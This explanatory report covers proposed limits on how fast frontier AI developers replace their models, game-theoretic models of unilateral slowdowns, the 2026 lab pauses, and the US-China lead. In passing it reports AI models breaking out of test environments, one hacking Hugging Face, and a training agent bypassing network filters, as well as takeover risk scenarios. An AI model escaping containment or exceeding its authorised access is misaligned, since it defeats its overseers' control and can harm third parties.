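# Unilateral limits on AI model succession and the problem of defection by rival developers and states

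## What a succession limit is and why adopting one alone is hard

A succession limit is a rule that limits how quickly an AI developer may replace its best model with a stronger one. It would apply to frontier developers, the few companies (and possibly state programmes) that train models at or near the best current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By the time a developer has trained a model, tested it and put it to use, its researchers have usually begun work on the next one, which becomes the successor once it outperforms the old one. Developers sell some successors and keep others in-house, where staff use them to write code and run experiments. A limit on public releases alone would not cover the models kept in-house.

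Interest in such limits rose sharply in the summer of 2026, when more than a thousand employees of these companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development. But a developer or country that slows down while its rivals carry on may lose its place to them. Whether one party can go first anyway depends on what the limit restricts and what each side would gain by ignoring it.

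### Why successors could outrun review

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of developing each new generation of AI models. The economist Samuel Hammond, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August 2026, argues that the slowness of human work automatically created a delay between releases. Researchers had months to probe what a new model could do, write better tests and harden the systems it might be able to attack.

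AI systems are now taking over parts of that work. The end point is recursive self-improvement, which Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes as AI systems designing and training their own successors, with each generation potentially building the next faster than people could. Hammond expects that a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which he estimates takes three to six months today, would then happen at least every 24 hours. Review does not speed up at the same rate. At that pace, a safety team that needs six weeks to examine a model would finish about forty generations behind.

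Nobody has observed such a regime, and the evidence that one is coming is mixed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and found good support for the claim that AI does a growing share of AI research, but much less for the claim that this has made capabilities grow faster. Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Fully automating AI research might only sustain the present trend, for instance if training data run short or if gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, do not carry over to messier work. Hammond also extends a straight line through recent release dates and gets a new frontier model every day by January 2027, though he wonders whether a daily cadence makes sense.

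A succession limit would restore the buffer by rule. It need not slow progress below its current speed. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Such a cap would not slow a developer unless the acceleration arrived.

### Four forms a limit could take

The idea stayed vague until August 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four concrete versions. The group, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote the proposals in under a week and calls them tentative.

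Its simplest proposal is a temporary halt on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce this by requiring companies to use their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models) only to answer outside customers' requests with finished models, which is called inference. Any chips not needed for this would stay idle. Nobody could train a successor, but companies could still prepare training data in advance and find cheaper ways to run existing models.

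A looser version would require companies to spend at least, for example, 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that useful discoveries from the safety research would add as much capability progress as another 5% of compute. Auditors with employee-like access would check the shares. They would not have to judge whether an experiment counts as safety or capability work, which the group thinks regulators could hardly do, because companies would have to publish nearly all the results from the safety share. A company that included capability research in that share would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors.

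The group's next proposal would allow AI research to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group recommends adopting either this rule or the pair of floors, but not both, though a government could still add the floor for safety research to the rule. A developer that completes a model every three months would have to do its research with a model three generations old, and one that completes a model every week would have to use a model almost forty generations old. The rule is therefore most restrictive when succession is fastest. It also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to match its own.

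The last proposal is a ceiling on assessed risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company's operations are to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require each company to stay under a threshold, for example 1% a month. That number comes from an illustration of a full-speed takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In the illustration, the takeoff lasts eighteen months and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, which good regulation might reduce to about 40%. Three companies, each at 1% a month for eighteen months, would together create roughly a 40% risk. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormous compared with the risk allowed in aviation, where the limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

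Of these, only the halt fixes the pace of succession, at zero. The nine-month rule delays the use of a successor in research, but a company may still train and sell new models as often as it can with older tools. The compute floors restrict an input, so succession speeds up again if researchers learn to get more from each chip. The group therefore wants the government to measure capabilities as well and adjust the percentages. The risk ceiling slows succession only where assessors judge speed dangerous, so a company with a strong safety case could go as fast as it liked. The AI Futures Project considers the ceiling the best of the four if done well, because a constant share of compute adds most of its extra time early, at low capability levels, when that time is least valuable. But the ceiling is also the easiest to abuse, because a biased assessor's judgement is much harder to expose than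 a false compute ledger.

### Two different games

Suppose two developers of similar strength each choose between keeping a limit and advancing at full speed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the outcomes as advocates of racing see them. The numbers only rank the outcomes from worst (0) to best (4).

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the limit | Both gain time: 3 each | Developer falls behind: 0. Rival leads: 4 |
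| Developer advances | Developer leads: 4. Rival falls behind: 0 | Both race: 2 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The developer does better by advancing whether the rival keeps the limit (4 against 3) or advances too (2 against 0). The same is true for the rival, so both advance and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both kept the limit.

Now suppose the other payoffs stay the same but leading alone is worth only 2, because a lone racer can still cause a disaster that ruins everyone, itself included. Advancing then pays 2 whatever the rival does, and keeping the limit pays 3 if the rival keeps it too. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side wants to slow down provided the other does. With these numbers, a developer should keep the limit if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than two in three.

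The two games need different remedies. In an assurance game, each side needs confidence that the other will keep to the limit, and inspection, open communication or a visible first step by one side may provide enough of it. These measures are not sufficient in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that knows its rival has slowed has all the more reason to advance. In that case, somebody has to change the payoffs, either by penalising whoever breaks the limit or by ensuring that defecting now leaves a developer worse off later. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, and that repeated play, with its threat of retaliation, can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt.

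Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, and Hammond likewise describes the companies as feeling locked into one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this description. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and add that each side can influence what the other does.

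Much of this disagreement stems from different beliefs about how dangerous the race is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster rises, or at least does not fall, as this gap widens. The firms can race or pace themselves. Pacing does not restrain a firm that is behind, which races to catch up, while the leader moves ahead by a distance it chooses and then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint between firms that start level is not. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria,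 much as in the assurance game. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

The model leaves out harm to society that does not affect the firms. If firms took that harm into account, restraint would be easier to sustain. The model also assumes at first that each firm can see how capable the other is. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a while before deployment, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

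When the risk of disaster is low, there may be no dilemma. In the payoffs of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe option expect 68 points each before accounting for disaster, against 59 each for two who always play safe. Mutual restraint becomes the better outcome only when the accumulated risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. That threshold depends on the numbers the experimenters chose, but the pattern matters because real developers may disagree about the risk. A company that fears disaster may face a rival that does not, and it would then have little reason to rely on that rival's assurances.

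### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories write that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may therefore need the option to buy time, but every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". So the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, though they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

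The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day. A copy of the list saved that evening by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta; 267 of the signers withheld their names. The total later passed 1,300 (Simon Willison gives 1,324). By a rough count from LinkedIn profiles that Mowshowitz quotes, about one in ten of Anthropic's staff and one in thirty of OpenAI's signed. The seniority of some signers partly makes up for these modest shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text.

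The signers agreed only on the request itself, according to their published comments, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Outside the group, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was too soft and that the request should have included the option to stop.

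The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected the first objections, including the suspicion that large companies call for caution to keep smaller competitors out. Two others concern unilateral limits and conflict with each other. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American companies paced themselves. Catalini's objection is an old one. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate over pausing AI, includes the argument that a one-sided pause lets China catch up and penalises the most careful companies.

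Sinofsky is right that a company has the power to stop. Most of the signatories are researchers and engineers who could not order a halt, but Amodei could, and OpenAI paused its model training that July after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The signatories doubt that stopping alone would make anyone safer. The experts Nolan spoke to think that a company slowing by itself would fall behind less cautious rivals, and that the companies therefore want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

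That argument is strongest if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving flatly denies that they are. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous that stopping is rational for each company on its own, and that one company stopping makes it easier for the others to follow. He grants that this conclusion depends on how great the danger is. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, was not yet persuaded in August, though he was less sure than he had been two weeks before. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the companies' past pledges to pause back at them that month, but those pledges do not settle the matter.

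### Companies under one government, states under none

Companies are in a different position from countries, though the statement groups them together. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all answer to the US government, which can bind them all at once and punish any that cheat. A company under such a rule no longer has to trust its domestic competitors, because the penalty changes their incentives as well as its own. The AI Futures Project believes the government could impose pacing on American developers today with little preparation, though some versions might need an act of Congress. Hammond prefers an agreement among the companies under the Defense Production Act, with narrow exemptions from antitrust law, because competitors who agree to slow down may otherwise violate it.

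No higher authority can impose a limit on states, so the United States and China would have to agree on the limit, on who inspects and on what the inspectors may see. The checks would have to work even against governments that can tamper with hardware or run data centres in secret. A US rule that binds every American developer is still a unilateral limit from China's point of view. Hammond would leave China until the American companies have solved their own collective action problem. Ball thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough for a start.

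Some doubt that the international half of the problem is pressing. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and thinks domestic pacing is worthwhile even if China never joins. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could pace AI unilaterally, given that the case for global coordination assumes that China might otherwise overtake the country.

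## What rival companies do when one developer slows

A company that slows down alone cannot control how its competitors respond. They may continue as before, slow down too, or speed up to take the position it gave up. How much the company's restraint improves safety depends largely on which they do. Economists have built several models of this response, but there is less evidence from practice, though OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in the summer of 2026 for their own reasons.

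### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team loses e, its enmity, if another team succeeds first. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

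Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level s, which is the probability that the winner avoids disaster. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the range of possible capabilities. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win, where e measures how much it minds a rival winning, so its expected gain is seε/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

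Only the winner's precautions matter in this model, so a team that alone chooses full safety mostly lets a less careful team win. But if all capabilities are public, the strongest team can choose a safety level of Δ/e and still win, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The teams choose only once, so the model doesn't cover how they would react to a rival slowing down.

### Gan's three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) quantifies the problem with a model of three AI developers. Each divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5%, and each developer chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed for the whole takeoff period.

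Gan uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative scenario of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk of catastrophe. He also assumes that full speed means spending half of all compute on capability research and that each lab's compute doubles every six months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) and his work on pairs of countries use the same takeoff scenario.

A lab that halves the share of its compute spent on research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens its takeoff only from 18 to about 22 months. The delay is small because research speed rises with the square root of compute, and compute keeps growing in the meantime.

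The extra months help because safety researchers keep learning. In Gan's scenario, a year of their work at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. When the extra months come also matters, because three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which a lab at full speed crosses in the last three months. Delay also adds some danger, because a lab spends longer operating models that are already dangerous.

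Each lab has an ordinary business worth B, and one of them will also win a commercial prize worth Π. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of this for everybody. If there is no catastrophe, the chance that lab 1 wins the prize is

p₁ = e^(−κT₁) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

where T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the months in which the three labs finish the takeoff, and κ (kappa) is how strongly the market rewards finishing early. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month. A head start of one year then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab that finishes a year before two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three finish together.

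Whether a lab should accept one more month of delay depends on how much that month reduces cumulative hazard, which Gan calls the value of a month, V. Cumulative hazard is the sum of each month's chance of catastrophe, assuming none has happened before that month. A cumulative hazard of H corresponds to a 1 − e^(−H) probability of catastrophe, so the 75% risk at full speed is a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

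Under a common rule, all the labs finish a month later and nobody's odds change. The only cost is that profits arrive later, which the labs value at the discount rate r. More delay is therefore worthwhile as long as

V ≥ r.

A lab deciding for itself faces a different sum. With N labs, it produces only one Nth of the danger, so its own delay saves V/N. It pays r for later profits and also loses κ(N−1)π/N in expected winnings, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything at stake. Multiplying both sides by N gives its condition:

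V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, and a prize worth half of everything at stake. The hurdle is then 0.25% a month under the common rule and about 8.3% for a racing lab (3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5). A lab acting alone therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the three labs would if they decided together.

A month of delay reduces risk a lot when research is fast and less as research slows. Racing labs stop slowing at 50% research, where the value of another month of delay has fallen to 8.3%. A common rule would take them down to 0.06%, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%.

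Most of the racing hurdle comes from the prize. If speed did not affect who won it, the labs would slow to 0.33% research on their own, with a risk of 12%. If the prize stayed but each lab had to count all the danger its own research adds, they would slow to 3.1%, with a risk of 33%. Either change would achieve much of what a common rule would, so Gan gives no single figure for how much of the race the prize explains.

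### One lab holds back

All three labs start at 50% research and a 75% risk. Gan then fixes one lab's research share at a low level and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one lab does this | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
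| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even a lab that almost stops achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Its rivals' slowdown accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points by which the risk falls. Had they stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger had nearly disappeared. Each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to almost a half, but its hurdle falls only from 8.3% to about 7.6%.

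The restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops to around 1%. If each lab's expected payoff is 100 when all three race, Gan's formulas give the restrained lab about 80 and its rivals about 210 each. All three would get about 330 if they kept to the same limit, but any of them could then do better by racing. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, even though the catastrophe would ruin all three labs.

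The 6% benchmark is optimistic, however, because it requires a takeoff of almost six years and the model includes no foreign developers who might use that time. If a common rule may delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, its best result is 7.7% research, a takeoff of 30 months and a risk of 47%. One lab's near-total stop, with a risk of 57%, compares better with that result than with the 6% benchmark.

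### When rivals speed up

Restraint by one lab can also make the others race harder. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But with more than two labs, each rival's chance of winning also moves closer to 50%, where a month's head start raises it the most.

Gan finds that in a level race, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if Π/B, the value of the prize relative to a lab's ordinary business, is greater than N(N−2), where N is the number of labs. They speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the other lab always slows. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business for rivals to slow, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's baseline has three labs and a ratio of exactly three, so a small cut by one lab gets no response. Only deep cuts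 produce the modest slowdown in the table.

More competitors also make the race faster, even before anyone tries to leave it. In Gan's calibration, two labs would spend 11% of their compute on capability research, three would spend 50% and four would spend 95%, the most the model allows. The risk rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These figures assume that adding labs does not increase the danger at a given pace. If each extra lab brings its own danger, the share of compute spent on capability research can fall as labs join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, up to five labs.

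When one of three labs nearly stops, its rivals in Gan's model stay at 35%, far above the 11% of two labs racing alone. Each lab in a two-lab race takes into account the half of the danger it produces, while each rival of a restrained lab still takes into account only a third. A merger might therefore calm the remaining competitors more than a pledge would, though merging would raise competition problems.

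Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a crowded market is more dangerous. In their model, firms share a fixed pool of resources and each must choose between speed and safety. When there are more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect the result to have negative value, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

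The effect of adding developers depends on how the danger works. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every player perishes if their unsafe activity crosses an unknown threshold, and additional players make the group less reckless. The large step is from one developer to two, so a company that slows down while at least two others carry on would leave that source of danger in place.

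### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan's model is more useful for its mechanism than for its percentages. Nobody has measured the risk of a takeoff or the productivity of safety research, and Gan presents his inputs as a scenario. He also chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50% of their compute on research. The 8.3% hurdle therefore follows from assuming that labs race at that level and is not evidence that they do.

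The result also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is 25% of the value at stake instead of 50%, and κ is unchanged, the labs race at only about 8% research and the risk falls to 49%. No value of κ produces the assumed race if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%.

Gan also reports a case with a 25% risk at full speed. The racing hurdle is then 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a gain of 21 points instead of 69. Gan reports no test of one lab's restraint for this case. If the two rivals stayed at 50%, his hazard formula would give a risk of 18% or 19%, a reduction that is again about 30% of the common rule's gain.

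That case, however, changes κ as well as the danger. To keep the labs at 50% research, Gan has to reduce κ to about 0.01, so a year's head start improves a lab's odds by only about 12% and the restrained lab gives up much less. If the danger is modest but the first company to arrive will take most of the market, the race should be much harder than in this case.

Each lab in the model also picks a single research share and keeps it for the entire takeoff. All the labs start at the same level, and the model leaves out income from customers during the takeoff. Gan is the sole author of the working paper, which has not been reviewed. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and he says he checked all of it himself.

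### When firms can react to each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can respond to each other, so the outcome of a unilateral slowdown depends on what the other firm does once it has caught up. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races to draw level. If the rival then slows as well, both stay safe indefinitely. If the rival keeps racing, the first firm has given up its lead for a short safe period, and its value is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

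That loss is only 1.5%, but it makes slowing irrational for a firm that expects its rival to keep racing. The intermediate range of risk, where racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, runs from (1−g)(α−β) to (1−g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. The range is (1−g)β wide, so it grows as each firm's progress does more harm to its rival's profit. Within the range, slowing is rational for a firm only if it expects its rival to slow too. Above it, the leader gains by slowing briefly even against a rival that never does, because the safe interval is worth more than the lost ground.

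Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Gan in making the danger depend on the most capable AI model in existence, whoever built it. If two equally advanced firms are at the limit of what is safe and one stops while the other races, the danger is the same as if both had raced. All the benefit of stopping must therefore come from the rival's response, whereas in Gan's model most of it comes from the restrained lab itself. Which approach is right depends on the kind of accident one fears. A leak or loss of control could happen at any lab with a strong enough model, so having fewer such labs would help. But if the danger begins with the first model to pass some threshold, a company in second place achieves little by stopping.

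Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about how rivals would respond. If one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and everybody may end up better off, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's baseline model, rivals also slow down in response to deep cuts, but only if the commitment is credible, and a lab that voluntarily adopts the share set by the common rule would gain by speeding up again. An announcement that the company can withdraw next month may not persuade anyone. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 does not solve this problem because it sets no limit on speed.

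### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced a two-week halt to deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, so the pause did not prevent a succession.

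Anthropic paused less of its work. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It kept releasing models, with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed the network filters and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI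 model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. The public learned of this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Both of OpenAI's training pauses had therefore ended well before December. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported under the headline *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The statement that training had resumed did not cover this release, and shelving it affected only outside customers.

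Rivals kept releasing models throughout. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a test model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8*. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on the third day of the September pause. Google opened restricted access to a new model on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*.

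The models that rivals released in September show little about how they responded to OpenAI's pause, because companies choose a model's design, reserve compute and start training long before release. Anthropic could not have built Opus 5.5 in response to a pause two days earlier. If Hammond is right that a new generation currently takes three to six months, the results of a rival's change of plans in late September would be unlikely to appear before the end of December, and might not appear before March 2027. A change in how much compute rivals gave to capability research, which is the quantity labs choose in Gan's model, would be a more direct sign, but companies seldom publish that figure.

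The pauses were also too short to give rivals much reason to change course. Eleven days is about 2% of an 18-month takeoff, and OpenAI had said it would resume once it had better safeguards. Both companies were also dealing with models that had broken out of test environments, so if a third company had slowed down that month, it might have been reacting to that danger rather than to OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, which fits either explanation.

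The pauses support Sinofsky's point, since OpenAI stopped twice while competitors carried on. In Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, a firm likewise slows briefly to protect itself and then resumes racing. But OpenAI stopped to repair its security and resumed as soon as it considered the repairs sufficient. Under a succession limit, a company would have to keep waiting after its own reasons for stopping had gone.

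## How long a country keeps its lead if it slows alone

A US succession limit would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so China might eventually catch up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On the simplest reading, each month of restraint shortens the lead by a month, so a six-month halt would erase a six-month lead.

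A country's lead over a rival can differ from the time the rival would need to catch up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes the two as backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The lead is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now, and the catch-up time is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The lead can be measured from past releases, but the catch-up time has to be forecast because it depends on how fast the follower would move once the leader had stopped.

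### Why a lead outlasts a halt of the same length

A follower that copies the leader loses part of its own speed when the leader halts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, splits the follower's progress into two parts. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion, meaning everything it gains from the leader's work through copying, published ideas, purchased data or theft, closes a fraction δ (delta) of the remaining gap each month. With a gap of G, the follower advances at a + δG, and if the leader stands still the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

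dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Diffusion is fastest just after the halt, when the leader's models can still do many things that the follower's cannot. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and in the last stretch the follower has little besides its own research. If the gap is G₀ at the moment of the halt, it reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The number u is the ratio of diffusion, or copying, to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. At u = 4, copying contributes four times as much as the follower's own research.

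Before the halt, the follower was keeping pace with the leader at a speed of a + δG₀, so the lead was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

T* / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

This ratio is 1 only for a follower that copies nothing, which would close a six-month lead six months after the leader halts. The ratio grows with u, so a given lead lasts longer after a halt when the follower depends more on the leader.

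Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures of a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time once the leader stops. These imply that diffusion accounts for roughly 80% of the follower's progress when the leader stops (u ≈ 3.9) and closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month (δ). The follower closes 41% of the original gap in the first three months, but only 12% in the last three of the 12. Almost a third of the gap remains after six months, when the simple reading has the follower drawing level.

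If the leader protects its work better and halves δ, while the gap and the follower's own research stay the same, u falls to about 2 and the catch-up time rises from 12 months to about 16. The time less than doubles because the follower's own research still closes the gap at its old rate. Gan's full model, in which compute grows and better models speed up research, gives 14.9 months for the same change. If the follower's own research doubles instead, the catch-up time in the constant-speed version falls from 12 months to about eight.

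The 80% is an inference from Gan's two starting numbers, the catch-up time and the lead, and it changes a lot when they do. If the catch-up time is 12 months, diffusion must supply 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

### Slowing without stopping

Most succession limits would slow the leader rather than halt it. If the leader advances at a steady speed ν (nu), the gap G changes by ν − a − δG each month, where a is the speed of the follower's own research and δG is what it gains by copying. The gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. The follower never overtakes a leader whose speed is at least a, because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes and must rely on its own research. If the leader is slower than that, the follower will eventually pass it unless the leader finishes the takeoff first.

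In Gan's calibrated model, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace at the same level of capability. Because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, the leader can hold that pace by spending about 0.86% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed.

This threshold is low, but the 0.06% share that three labs would choose under a common rule in Gan's domestic model is even lower. A leader that kept to that share while a foreign follower raced would lose its lead after about 13.6 months.

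A leader that stays ahead may also still not be safe. The next table applies Gan's constant-speed formula and his square-root rule to the follower with a six-month lag. It shows how long the leader could stop completely without losing its lead after a long period of slower progress.

| Research compute the leader keeps | Leader's pace | Catch-up time once the gap has settled |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 12 months |
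| 50% | 71% | 9.4 months |
| 25% | 50% | 6.8 months |
| 10% | 32% | 3.3 months |
| 4% | 20% | about 0 |

(The threshold here is 20% of full pace instead of 13%, because this version leaves out the growth of compute and research productivity.)

A leader that gives up three quarters of its research compute is never overtaken. But if it later discovers a danger that requires a full stop, it can stop for less than seven months, down from twelve. A country that uses up its lead on a long slowdown early in the takeoff will not have it for a halt near the end, when the models are more dangerous.

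A country that loses its lead may regain it. Gan models a case in which the leader waits for 36 months while the follower advances. The follower passes the leader after a year, but the leader restarts with far more compute and finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. Whether being overtaken matters then depends on what the follower could do with a temporary lead, for instance in a military confrontation. The result also depends on the follower being very weak, with its own research producing only as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would.

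### How far behind China is

The most systematic measurement of the lead comes from Epoch AI, which gives each model a single score for general capability. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculates how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025.

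Later estimates are close to that average but differ on which way the gap is moving. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open models had come within four to seven months of the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. That finding covers only cybersecurity tasks. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that new American restrictions could widen it to nine months.

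All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argued in December 2026 that this makes them understate the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter adds about two months to Epoch's figure to account for this, though that adjustment is a personal estimate.

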